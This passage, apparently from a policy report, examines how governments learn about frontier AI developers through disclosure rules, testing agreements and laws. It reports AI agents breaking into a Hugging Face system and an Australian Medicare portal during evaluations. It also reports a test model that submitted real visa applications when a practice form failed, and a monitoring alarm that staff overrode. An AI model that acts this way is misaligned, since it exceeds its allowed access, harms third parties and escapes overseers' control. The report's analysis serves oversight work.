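As a result, there is good independent evidence of what OpenAI's agents did but very little of what the company did. OpenAI is the only source for the missed warnings, the date of discovery and the claim about better monitoring. It hired the security company CrowdStrike to validate its key findings, but CrowdStrike was working for OpenAI. A regulator deciding whether to let the company restart its evaluations would need an investigator who could ask why nobody stopped them on 27 June.

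### The Medicare portal

The Hugging Face attack led OpenAI to review old training and evaluation runs, which is how it found the Australian breach. An agent researching medical spending had broken into a portal that publishes statistics from Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. According to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, OpenAI said that the agent saw aggregate health statistics and internal file names, and that the company found no evidence of access to patient records.

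OpenAI published its 37-page report on Hugging Face on 26 August, two weeks after its security team had documented the Medicare breach. The report doesn't mention Medicare. OpenAI had a good reason not to publish the details, since the portal was still vulnerable and other attackers might have used them, but that reason didn't justify keeping them from the Australian government. The case shows that a company can disclose one incident at length while the public and the government concerned know nothing of another.

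Much of what is known about the notice comes from nearly 100 pages of emails and text messages. The government tabled them in parliament on 23 November, at the request of Senator Fatima Payman. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* gives a timeline based on them:

| Date (Australian time) | What happened |
|---|---|
| 10 September, 2.42am | OpenAI emails an address that Services Australia, which runs Medicare, provides for security tips from the public |
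| 11 September, 2.12pm | Services Australia's security staff find the email |
| 15 September | They confirm the flaw, inform the Australian Signals Directorate and take the portal offline |
| 17 September | They brief the responsible minister's advisers |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute learn of the breach |

The portal stayed open for 88 days after the break-in. OpenAI took up to 54 days to discover the breach, then said nothing about it for at least 29 more. The government then took five days to close the portal. The government's AI specialists were among the last officials to hear about the breach. One of the minister's representatives suggested asking the specialists for advice "as we will get asked when they were advised".

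The public learned of the breach on 24 September, after Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced it in New York. Six days earlier, the head of information security at Services Australia had said he would ask OpenAI not to publish anything without mutual agreement. A short delay was defensible because officials were still checking what the agent had done, but the portal had already been offline for three days. A government that learns of a breach in confidence can keep it from the public for its own reasons.

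Faster confidential reporting would have closed the hole about 26 days sooner under the three-day rule above. There is no public evidence that anyone else exploited it during that time, so it isn't clear that earlier notice would have prevented any harm. Monitoring could have done more, since OpenAI might have stopped the agent while it was trying to get in.

The Australian government could also have monitored its own portal better. According to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026), Albanese said that investigators would examine why government systems had failed to detect the breach. Services Australia didn't detect the intruder in June, but a website's owner can do so without knowing anything about the AI model behind the intrusion, as Hugging Face did in July.

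### What OpenAI told the Australian inquiry

On 6 October Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, apologised to a parliamentary inquiry in Sydney. He said OpenAI had delayed telling those affected because it wanted to understand more of the facts first, but had since learned that it was better to inform people even with partial information. This is surely right for a security flaw, because the owner of a website can take it offline before anyone knows exactly what an intruder saw.

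Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that Kwon also agreed the breach "might not have been discovered" without OpenAI's email. In this case, the government relied on the developer to report itself. OpenAI told the committee it would welcome mandatory reporting, which the government was considering.

By then OpenAI had confirmed that its agents had accessed data, some of it non-public, on at least five Australian government websites. It had informed more than 100 organisations worldwide about security incidents involving its agents. It was searching around 50 petabytes of records for such incidents, using its models and about 7,000 specialised chips. Each day of the search cost more than $500,000, which was more than the cost of all the model access that METR and Redwood used in their investigation. An outside body could check samples of the search,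 but could hardly repeat it without the developer's records and computing power.

The search goes back only to November 2025, so it won't find earlier incidents. Kwon said that OpenAI would now notify affected parties immediately. According to press reports quoted by a ministerial staffer, the company had also promised in September to publish incidents within six business days if they were "ready for disclosure", and within 12 if they needed a minor investigation. OpenAI decides what counts as "ready", which limits how much the promise guarantees.

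Anthropic's head of safeguards, Dave Orr, told the same hearing that his company had found no similar cases involving Australian government websites. This is mildly reassuring, but how much so depends on how much of its records Anthropic had searched, since OpenAI did not know about the Medicare breach until it went looking.

### The missing dates at Anthropic and Google

Anthropic disclosed its breaches nine days after OpenAI admitted its part in the Hugging Face attack, but outsiders don't know when Anthropic discovered them. If Anthropic had known about the earliest breach since April, it could have warned other developers, and OpenAI might have tightened its test environment before July. If Anthropic found the breaches only in July, it had nothing to share before then, and only better monitoring would have helped.

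Google's case has the same gap. If the company knew in May, a duty to report could have informed officials months before the press did. Google may even have told a government in confidence, in which case officials already knew what the public didn't. A reporting deadline would have changed nothing if Google didn't know until September.

Generalising from these few cases would be risky, because they became public in unusual ways. Hugging Face noticed its intruder, a journalist found out about Google's breach, and a senator obtained the Medicare documents. For most of the 100 or more organisations that OpenAI has notified, the public doesn't know when the incident happened, when OpenAI discovered it, or whether any government has heard about it.

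## What governments can now demand and what they receive

No federal AI law required OpenAI, Anthropic or Google to tell American officials what their agents had done in 2026. Fischer and Presta (2026), in *AI Goes Off Script*, observe that companies now decide how, when and what to report after such incidents. California and the European Union require reporting, although their rules leave out much. Britain relies on developers' consent.

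### The duty that ended in 2025

For almost 15 months, the United States required some AI developers to report their plans to the government. President Biden's executive order of 30 October 2023 imposed this requirement under the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct industry for national defence. Any company training, or planning to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations had to tell the Commerce Department. It also had to report how it protected the model's weights and what its testers had found when they tried to make the model misbehave. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report each cluster's location and computing power.

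In September 2024 the department proposed to collect this information every quarter, including the training a company planned for the next six months. Officials would have had several developers' plans at once. They would have relied on the companies for test results, but could have compared a planned training run with the size of the company's cluster. The department never finished the rule, and President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025 (Congressional Research Service, *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

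### Testing by agreement

The federal government now gets much of its independent knowledge of frontier models from tests that developers agree to. In 2024, Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to give CAISI's parent institute access to their major new models before and after release. The Congressional Research Service notes that these agreements left out other frontier companies and did not provide for making the results public. Google, Microsoft and xAI signed agreements in May 2026. They would supply models with reduced or disabled safeguards, according to Engadget's *Google, Microsoft and xAI agree to provide US government with early AI model access*. The following month, officials were reportedly pressing Meta to share its models too (Moon, 2026, *US government reportedly urging Meta to share its AI models*).

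However, the agreements focus on releases, and the published descriptions include no requirement that a company submit a model it uses only internally.

CAISI, now CAISSI, also gets only $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart receives, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House*. If five developers each submitted three major models a year, its budget would come to about $670,000 per model, including salaries. By comparison, OpenAI gave METR and Redwood Research about $400,000 worth of model access to investigate a single incident. The centre also has no permanent director, and two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to one of its own offices.

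### Access under the June 2026 order

Trump created a second channel on 2 June 2026 with Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). This channel involves the intelligence agencies much more heavily. Officials measure a model's cyber capabilities with a classified benchmark, and the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides whether the model is a "covered frontier model". A developer can then give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure.

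The 30-day period ends when partners get the model, which may be earlier than the public release, though people often describe it as 30 days before public release. If partners get the model two weeks before the public, a full review would begin about 44 days before public release, which is enough time for a fairly thorough cyber test.

Biden's order made companies report their plans, whereas Trump's order lets them offer a model once they are ready to share it and disclaims any power to license models. PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished 17 months ago* (2026) therefore overstates its case in calling the change since January 2025 a full circle. Developers can, but don't have to, ask whether a model still under development is likely to qualify, which may give officials some warning.

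The Congressional Research Service warns of gaps if major developers decline to take part, if the criteria are too narrow, or if the review is too short to find the risks. The criteria do look narrow, because the benchmark covers only cyber capabilities. A model that was unusually good at helping design a pathogen but mediocre at hacking might not qualify. The 30 days would never begin for a model that stayed inside the company.

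In early July, officials were negotiating voluntary standards with the companies, including benchmarks, timelines and rules on who gets access (Stan, 2026, *US in talks with AI companies over voluntary standards for new models*). The White House finished the framework in August but kept it secret. De Mooy (2026) argues in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer About Its Secretive Frontier AI Framework* that officials could keep their tests classified while publishing yearly figures on how many models they reviewed, how long the reviews took and what they decided. Without such figures, outsiders can't tell whether every major developer takes part.

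Knowledge may also be scattered across government agencies. *Transparency concerns plague AI assessment work in US* (Whitford, 2026) describes an apparent lack of coordination between the civilian and intelligence agencies. If CAISI has tested one developer's model and the NSA has tested another's, neither agency can compare the models unless they share results.

The government has stronger powers to stop a model than to learn about it. In June it used an export control order to make Anthropic withdraw its most advanced models for 19 days. But De Mooy notes that it can't force companies to hand over their models under Order 14409 unless it invokes something like the Defense Production Act. An agency that can stop models but gets no regular reports on them may well stop the wrong one or act too late.

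### What the accord tells the government

On 29 September 2026 Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's term for AI. Each company promised four layers of control, which Mascellino (2026) sets out in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*:

1. Internal controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and after deployment.
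2. An internal team that checks the controls and makes sure that someone fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board that oversees the other three.

The accord gives the government no information, since none of its four promises mentions a report to any official. In the text reproduced in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), the board committee is to "receive reports" from the controls teams and the auditors. The accord is also voluntary, and it says only that turning these steps into law may make sense as the technology develops.

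Officials and the companies met on 3 December to set dates. According to CNA (2026), the companies agreed that by 31 December they would form the internal team, hire the external auditor, and announce a process for putting the internal controls in place. Minimum internal standards for the controls are to follow by 31 January 2027. The companies "will aim to" have the board committee meet by that date to review compliance.

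Officials will learn from these milestones whether each company has an auditor and has announced a process, but not what the auditor found. The chair of the administration's AI task force and the National Cyber Director jointly run a working group on the accord. They can ask, but the accord doesn't oblige anyone to answer.

The audits are also narrow, because they check whether controls operate as intended, and controls can do that and still be too weak. Before the Hugging Face attack, for example, OpenAI's alarm worked but staff let the evaluation continue. An auditor who checked only the alarm might have passed it. Business Standard's *US AI accord* reports that the accord sets no single testing method and provides for no common government-appointed auditor, so six audits may be hard to compare.

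Even so, a small change could make the accord a useful source of information for the government. If each auditor sent its report to a federal agency as well as to the board, officials would for the first time have an outsider's account of the controls at all six companies.

### A task force that asks for reports

Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October 2026 and named Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead it. Its first case came within days, when Anthropic disclosed that a model under test had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications between May and August. The model had been told to fill in a practice copy of a government form, and when the copy failed to load, it found the real form on a State Department website. Anthropic itself reported the submissions to the government, and the department said it had processed none of them.

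The Force responded that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models (Hoefer, 2026, *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*). At its first formal meeting, on 15 October, it put Emil Michael, an under secretary at the defence department, in charge of designing a reporting process. The process should warn the government early of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). The Force didn't discuss any new laws or rules at the meeting.

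So no AI reporting statute backs the word "must". A company might still comply, especially after what happened to Anthropic in June, but it would decide for itself what counts as an incident and when the reporting period begins. The Force is considering a firmer rule, and its charter reportedly covers whether the law should require companies to report breaches, hacking and attempts to bypass safeguards (Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*). Clayton cited the visa applications as one reason to consider compulsory reporting (MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’*, 2026).

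CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* reports that on 12 November Michael was still describing progress towards national standards for incident reports. The Force has 120 days to report to the president, so its deadline falls in the first half of February 2027. Until then, federal officials will mostly learn of an incident when a company or victim chooses to tell them, or when they read about it.

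### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and most of its duties fall on those with yearly revenue above $500 million. Developers must publish some information and report other information to the state.

| What the developer must provide | Who sees it |
|---|---|
| A framework for managing catastrophic risk, including risk from internal use | The public |
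| A report with each new model, summarising its risk assessments and the part outside evaluators played | The public |
| Summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use | State emergency officials only |
| Reports of critical safety incidents | State officials; the public gets an anonymous yearly digest, starting in 2027 |

The requirement in the third row is unusual because it gives a government regular information about models that a company may never release. The developer sends a summary every three months, unless it tells the state that it has chosen another "reasonable schedule". The summary need not include the model's test scores, its planned release date or the share of research that AI does, and Kwon and Casper found no mechanism for checking it. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, which is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company that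 takes in $500 million a year and a far smaller share for the largest developers.

SB 53's definition of a critical incident leaves out most of what happened in 2026. It covers theft of model weights, tampering with them, and loss of control of a model, but only if death or injury results. It also covers harm from a catastrophic risk, and a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. According to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, Californian officials said the Hugging Face attack fell below the threshold. Nobody was hurt, so only the deception clause could easily have applied.

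In the autumn of 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom also signed laws about the people who check AI systems. AB 1405 deals with a public registry of AI auditors and SB 813 with standards for the organisations that verify AI systems. They may make auditors more trustworthy, but they don't send officials any new information about a developer. A panel of experts that Newsom convened went further in November. Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026) lists its recommendations, several of which would improve what the state knows:

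- Independent auditors would have to test models, and state officials might assign auditors to companies instead of letting companies hire them.
- Developers would report more kinds of incident, within 48 hours instead of 15 days.
- Developers would disclose how much computing power they use to automate AI development.
- Whistleblower protection would extend to contractors and former employees.

The proposal to have the state assign auditors addresses a real weakness. Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing that auditors are under "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with companies so they keep getting work. An auditor assigned by the state wouldn't need to worry about being invited back. The panel would also let state officials order an emergency shutdown when a company refuses to contain a dangerous system. None of this is law yet, and the legislature returns on 7 December.

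New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It requires large developers to publish their safety protocols and to report safety incidents to the state within 72 hours of determining that one has occurred. A new office in the Department of Financial Services, which already supervises banks and insurers, will oversee the developers. At first the office will depend heavily on what companies tell it, but it is part of a regulator that is used to examining private records.

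Illinois's SB 315 differs from the California and New York laws by adding mandatory safety audits, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders, And Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026). How much Illinois officials learn from the audits will depend on how much of the auditor's evidence they see, since they would learn little from a summary that a company complied.

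### The European Union

The EU has the strongest formal powers of the governments considered here. Its AI Act applies to any company that puts a general-purpose model on the European market, including American ones. The law treats a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold, as posing systemic risk unless the company shows otherwise. The company must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model crossing this threshold, or of learning that it will. Developers book computing power well in advance, so they often know before a training run ends, and sometimes before it starts, that it will cross the threshold. This requirement is the closest surviving equivalent of the American duty to report planned training, although the notice needn't say when the company will release the model.

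The EU's Code of Practice sets out how companies can meet the Act's duties. Signatories give the AI Office their safety framework and, by the time they put a model on the market, a model report. The report describes the model, the risks the company found, its tests and its safeguards, and explains why the company considers the remaining risk acceptable. In the framework, the company must also estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest level of risk any of its models has reached. It can give a range of dates or a probability. Such forecasts may be vague, but a government preparing defences could use them. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta declined in July 2025 but still has to obey the Act.

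The Commission can go beyond these documents if it has doubts:

1. Under Article 91 it can request documents and other information. The request must state its purpose, set a deadline and mention the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers.
2. Under Article 92 it can evaluate the model, or appoint independent experts to do so, if the documents aren't enough or if it needs to investigate a systemic risk. It can request access through the model's interface or by other technical means, including access to source code.
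3. It can then require the company to reduce the risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has also been able to fine companies up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer with a turnover of €20 billion could face a fine of up to €600 million. The threat of such fines makes an information request under Article 91 much harder to ignore than a letter from the Super Intelligence Force.

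The Commission has the power to check, but it needs staff who know what to ask for, and it might not ask until something looks wrong. The code requires outside evaluators in many cases, but a company can skip them if, for example, its new model is similar to one it has already shown to be safe enough. The rules don't require an independent investigation after an incident. GovAI reports that OpenAI notified the EU authorities about the Hugging Face attack, but the outside investigation by METR and Redwood Research happened because OpenAI agreed to it.

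How much European regulators can learn about internal use is also uncertain. Most of the Act's duties begin when a company puts a model on the market. One recital, an explanatory paragraph before the legal text, exempts some purely internal uses but says models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant obligations. A recital can guide interpretation but can't create a duty by itself. If a company used a model for six months to build its successors before selling it anywhere, the AI Office might have little more than the early notice about computing power until the model report arrived.

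The public sees much less than the AI Office. Signatories publish summaries of their frameworks and model reports only when necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks, and officials must protect trade secrets.

### How the incident deadlines compare

| System | Deadline | Recipient |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | State emergency officials; for imminent risks, an appropriate authority such as the police |
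| New York, RAISE Act, from January 2027 | 72 hours | Department of Financial Services |
| EU Code of Practice | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm | AI Office |
| US federal government | "Immediately", without an AI reporting law | Super Intelligence Force |
| United Kingdom | None specific to frontier AI | – |

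OpenAI's breach of the Australian Medicare portal illustrates how much these deadlines matter. OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August and told Australia on 10 September. Counting from 12 August, a 15-day limit would have expired on 27 August, a 72-hour limit on 15 August, and the 48-hour limit that the Californian panel proposes on 14 August. Australia would have been told 14 days sooner under a 15-day limit, and another 13 days sooner under a 48-hour limit.

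Under SB 53, the breach almost certainly wouldn't have counted as an incident, because nobody was hurt, so changing California's reporting deadline alone would have made no difference. Even if it had counted, the report would have gone to California, whose officials would then have needed to warn Australia. For incidents like those of 2026, a broader definition of an incident and a duty to tell the victim would help more than a shorter deadline.

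### Britain's access without a law

No British statute gives AISI the right to see a model. AISI tests models with developers' permission, and this has given it deeper access than most regulators can demand, including to models with their filters switched off. It publishes many of its results. If its budget is eight times that of CAISSI, it has about $80 million a year, which pays for the kind of tests that took months to build.

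Developers also benefit from the tests, but a developer that was in financial trouble or expected a bad result could refuse them or give AISI less time for them. AISI couldn't order it to hand over documents, and British ministers couldn't fine it under any frontier AI law.

AISI probably hears about some release dates informally, because it has to schedule its tests. It has no right to a list of upcoming training runs or to regular figures on internal use. Its great strength is that it runs the same tests on many companies' models, so it can tell how far one is ahead of another, at least for the models it receives.

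### Bills before Congress

As of 2 December 2026, Congress had not passed a comprehensive AI law (Keith 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). The bill with the most detailed reporting duties is the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, which Republican Jay Obernolte introduced in July with cosponsors including Democrat Lori Trahan. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) lists the bill's main requirements as model cards, risk-management frameworks, independent audits and incident reports, with heavier duties for larger developers. The bill would also let the commerce secretary suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026).

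As introduced, the bill could also reduce the information states receive. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) explains that Section 9(b) would bar states from imposing their own duties on risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. If the federal duties were weaker or Commerce enforced them poorly, state and federal officials together might know less than they do under SB 53.

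Trahan has been rewriting the bill. According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), her version would let stricter state laws stand, expand incident reporting, and add disclosure and audits for AI systems that help build new models. The last change would fill one of the largest gaps in what governments know. Obernolte hadn't agreed to the changes by the end of November. The current Congress ends in early January, and any bill it hasn't passed by then will have to be reintroduced.

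Anthropic has circulated its own draft bill. Independent evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and report to it within 72 hours of finishing an assessment that found an imminent risk (CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*). Only a federal judge could then halt the model, at the department's request. The bill would give evaluators a way to report directly to the government, which METR's published arrangement with Anthropic lacks. However, as reported, the duty covers only risks of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. An evaluator might therefore not have to report that a company had halved its testing time.

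Congress can also demand information without a new law. Democrats will control both chambers from January, and Lau and colleagues record promises to investigate AI companies' disclosure of incidents. A committee can subpoena documents and testimony. A state that sues can also compel them, and California's attorney general sued OpenAI in November over its agents' cyberattacks. These methods can uncover decisions that no routine report would mention, but usually months after the event and only one company at a time.

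### Plans and comparisons

Governments now receive a reasonable amount of information about released models and their safeguards. They receive less about models in internal use, for which California's confidential summaries are the main compulsory source. No system compared here requires a regular figure on AI R&D automation, although Trahan and the Californian panel would both change this. Governments learn about resources for safety, if at all, from descriptions of completed tests.

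The most serious gap is the lack of information about developers' plans. In the earlier example, the official saw in quarterly returns that two developers were cutting their tests, but no existing system would give her those returns. Under the EU code, the model reports would reach her around 1 and 5 December, after both companies had finished testing. California's summaries might arrive in time, but they needn't contain either company's dates. If both companies took part, an American official might learn of a forthcoming release up to 30 days before partners got the model. She could then ask for the missing tests, but the companies would already have made their launch plans.

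The EU comes closest to closing this gap without new legislation. The Commission could use Article 91 to ask every major developer for the same few facts on the same day, such as planned release dates, days of testing and the best internal model's scores. It would have to justify the request as necessary for supervising compliance, and a company might argue that a model it hadn't yet put on the market fell outside the Act. But a common request would let the Commission compare developers, which it can't do from reports that each company has written in its own way.

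The information American officials need to compare AI developers is scattered. The NSA can apply one classified benchmark to every model it receives, but only for cyber capabilities. CAISSI has a small budget and agreements with five companies. California gets internal-use summaries in formats that the companies choose, and the accord's audits go to six separate boards.

| System | What reaches the government | Compulsory? | Does anyone check it? | What the public sees |
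|---|---|---|---|---|
| US order of 2023 (revoked January 2025) | Current and planned training, security, test results, large clusters | Yes | Little routine checking | Almost nothing |
| CAISI agreements | Major new models to test | No | Yes, officials test the models | Very little since mid-2026 |
| US Order 14409 | Models for up to 30 days before partners get them | No | Yes, for cyber capabilities | The order, but not the framework |
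| White House accord | Nothing under its terms | No | Outside auditors, who report to the board | The promises and milestones |
| Super Intelligence Force | Incidents that companies report | Not by any AI law | No settled method yet | Whatever officials or companies announce |
| California, SB 53 | Internal-use summaries and critical incidents | Yes | No routine verification | Frameworks and model reports |
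| New York and Illinois | Incident reports | Yes, in New York from January 2027 | Safety audits in Illinois | Developers' safety plans |
| European Union | Notice of large models, frameworks, model reports, incidents, and documents on request | Yes, though the code itself is voluntary | Outside evaluators in many cases; the Commission can test | Some summaries |
| United Kingdom | Models to test, often with filters off | No | Yes, AISI tests the models | Many of AISI's results |

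## The case against giving governments a separate view

A government would have to keep a file on every frontier developer to get the missing plans and comparisons. Some critics worry about who might steal or publish these files, and others worry about what officials would do with them.

### Leaks

Hackers have stolen sensitive government information before. In 2015 the US Office of Personnel Management found that intruders had taken background-check records on about 21.5 million people. In 2023 hackers linked to China read the email of Gina Raimondo, then the commerce secretary, whose department now houses CAISI.

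A central government file gives spies a second place to steal each developer's plans, and a single theft there exposes all of them. Suppose that each year a spy has a 10% chance of stealing each of five developers' plans and a 5% chance of stealing a government file that covers all five, with each chance independent of the others. The file raises the risk to any one developer from 10% to 14.5%, but it raises the spy's chance of getting all five sets of plans from one in 100,000 to about one in 20.

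The damage from a theft depends on what the agency keeps. A regulator can make most of its decisions without weights, code or training methods, and its testers can work on computers the developer controls. A planned release date is worth almost nothing to a thief once the model is out, and an agency that deleted old dates would never hold more than a few months of them. These precautions would help a lot, but they can't remove the comparison between developers, which is the main reason for collecting the information and probably what a spy would most want. If the comparison reached the developers, it could also make them less careful, as some of the race models predict.

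### Trade secrets

The leading American case on trade secrets that companies give to regulators is *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984). To sell pesticides, Monsanto had to register them with the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and submit health and safety data, which had cost more than $23 million to produce. The law allowed the EPA to publish some of this data and to use it when judging competitors' products. Monsanto argued that the government was taking its property without compensation, which the Fifth Amendment forbids.

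The Supreme Court agreed that trade secrets can be property. Whether the government had taken Monsanto's depended on what the law promised when the company submitted the data.

| When Monsanto submitted the data | What the law promised | Would disclosure be a taking? |
|---|---|---|
| Before October 1972 | Nothing definite | No |
| October 1972 to September 1978 | Confidentiality for data marked as trade secrets | Yes |
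| After September 1978 | Limited protection, with the limits stated in advance | No |

A law on frontier AI could therefore require developers to file their plans, as long as it specified beforehand what officials may do with them and officials complied. However, the Court's reasoning about the last period relied on Monsanto getting permission to sell a regulated product in return. American developers don't need permission to release a model, so a court might be less sympathetic to the government. In *Philip Morris v. Reilly* (2002), a federal appeals court struck down a Massachusetts law that made tobacco companies list the ingredients of each brand and let the state publish the lists. The companies objected mainly to publication, so a duty to file in confidence should be much easier to defend.

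Monsanto could ask for compensation, but it couldn't stop the disclosure. Compensation would be a poor remedy for a developer whose competitor had learned its release date, because no court could easily put a value on a lost six-week lead.

Companies also worry that competitors could get their filings through the Freedom of Information Act, which lets anyone request federal records. The act's fourth exemption lets agencies withhold trade secrets and confidential commercial information obtained from a person or company. In *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), the Supreme Court held that information counts as confidential at least when its owner normally keeps it private and the government has promised to do the same. A developer's planned release dates would qualify under such a promise. Under a separate criminal law, the Trade Secrets Act, federal employees who disclose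 trade secrets without authority face up to a year in prison and the loss of their jobs.

When officials test a model themselves, the fourth exemption may not cover the results unless they reveal something the company supplied, because officials produced the results rather than obtaining them from the company. Congress could protect such results by naming them in a statute. Officials could instead classify them, but that would also keep them from people with a good reason to see them.

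### Whether officials would understand the information

Officials may collect information that they can't interpret. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* puts CAISI's funding this year at about $15 million, made up of $10 million from Congress and half of a two-year loan. It reports that AISI has almost six times as much money and more than three times as many staff. The earlier eightfold comparison left out the loan. The documents that accompanied OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 list several vulnerabilities that AISI found and none from CAISI.

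More money wouldn't be enough if decision-makers ignored the experts. CAISI has some of the strongest technical staff in Washington, including Paul Christiano, who used to lead alignment work at OpenAI. It seems to have tested Anthropic's model days before the June 2026 export control order, which led Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 and Mythos 5. But Transformer concludes that CAISI's evaluations had little influence on what happened.

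Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security, read the research report that apparently prompted the order. She says its findings should never have led to export controls, according to thezvi's *The Once And Future Fable #3*, a commentary highly critical of the government. Her opinion is well informed, but she appears to be the only outside expert who has read the report. In a separate case about the Pentagon, federal judge Rita Lin found that officials had relied on "a core misunderstanding about how Anthropic's technology works", according to Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government’s Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation*. Lin thought Anthropic could easily have corrected the misunderstanding if officials had let the company respond.

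These cases are good evidence that officials can misread what they learn, but they don't support keeping officials ignorant, because a government that knows less can still issue orders. It would be better to require decision-makers to get a written assessment from technical staff and hear the developer's response before acting, except in an emergency. Congress could also pay for more expertise. One House bill would raise CAISI's authorised funding to $20 million, and a broader draft would have authorised $100 million.

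### Capture

Officials who work closely with a company may come to see things as it does, especially if they need its goodwill to do their jobs. Economists and political scientists call this regulatory capture. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) let Boeing employees do much of the certification work for the 737 MAX. Two of the planes crashed, in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. A House committee's 2020 report described FAA managers overruling their own technical experts at Boeing's request.

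AI testers are vulnerable to the same pressure. A developer can refuse to deal with AISI or CAISI, and the people who best understand frontier models have often worked for companies that make them. OpenAI has urged the administration to preserve CAISI's power, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, which reprints a Wall Street Journal report. OpenAI may value competent testing, but a company might also prefer a friendly tester without legal powers to a stricter one with them.

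An agency could avoid this problem by not hiring from the industry, but it would then have fewer people who understood the models. In April 2026 the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, after four days as CAISI's head. According to Transformer, this was partly because of the administration's hostility to Anthropic. The centre became less open to suspicion of favouring Anthropic, but it lost a respected expert, and its staff had reason to fear the White House.

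A legal right of access would protect officials from capture better than voluntary access, because they wouldn't have to stay on good terms with a company to get its records. Seeing several developers' records also makes it harder for one of them to persuade officials that its practices are normal. Officials who depend entirely on what companies publish are hardly safer from capture, since the companies choose everything those officials read.

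### Two disputes with Anthropic

If only the government knows what each company has, it could use that knowledge to reward its friends, threaten its critics or take over a model it wants. Two disputes in 2026 suggest that this worry is reasonable, although neither arose from information held by a safety regulator.

Anthropic had a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million but would not let the Pentagon use its Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose and argued that a supplier shouldn't decide what the military may do with a product. In February 2026, after negotiations broke down, President Trump told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a supply chain risk, a label the government had historically reserved for foreign adversaries.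 Days earlier, according to MeriTalk's *Federal Judge Rules DOD Anthropic Supply Risk Designation Is Illegal*, Hegseth had proposed using the Defense Production Act to force Anthropic to provide its technology.

Anthropic sued in two courts because the government had relied on two laws, and the courts disagreed. In California, Judge Lin ruled on 27 August that the designation under one of the laws was illegal retaliation for Anthropic's public criticism. She didn't believe officials feared sabotage, partly because they had wanted to force the company to supply the same technology and were still discussing its newer Mythos model.

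On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under the second law by two votes to one. Associated Press' *Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the majority had no reason to doubt Anthropic's good intentions, but thought the Pentagon could reasonably fear that Anthropic would alter Claude to refuse national security work. By then the government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the government's version of Claude after deployment. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, 2026) explains that the court found it enough that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory send updates.

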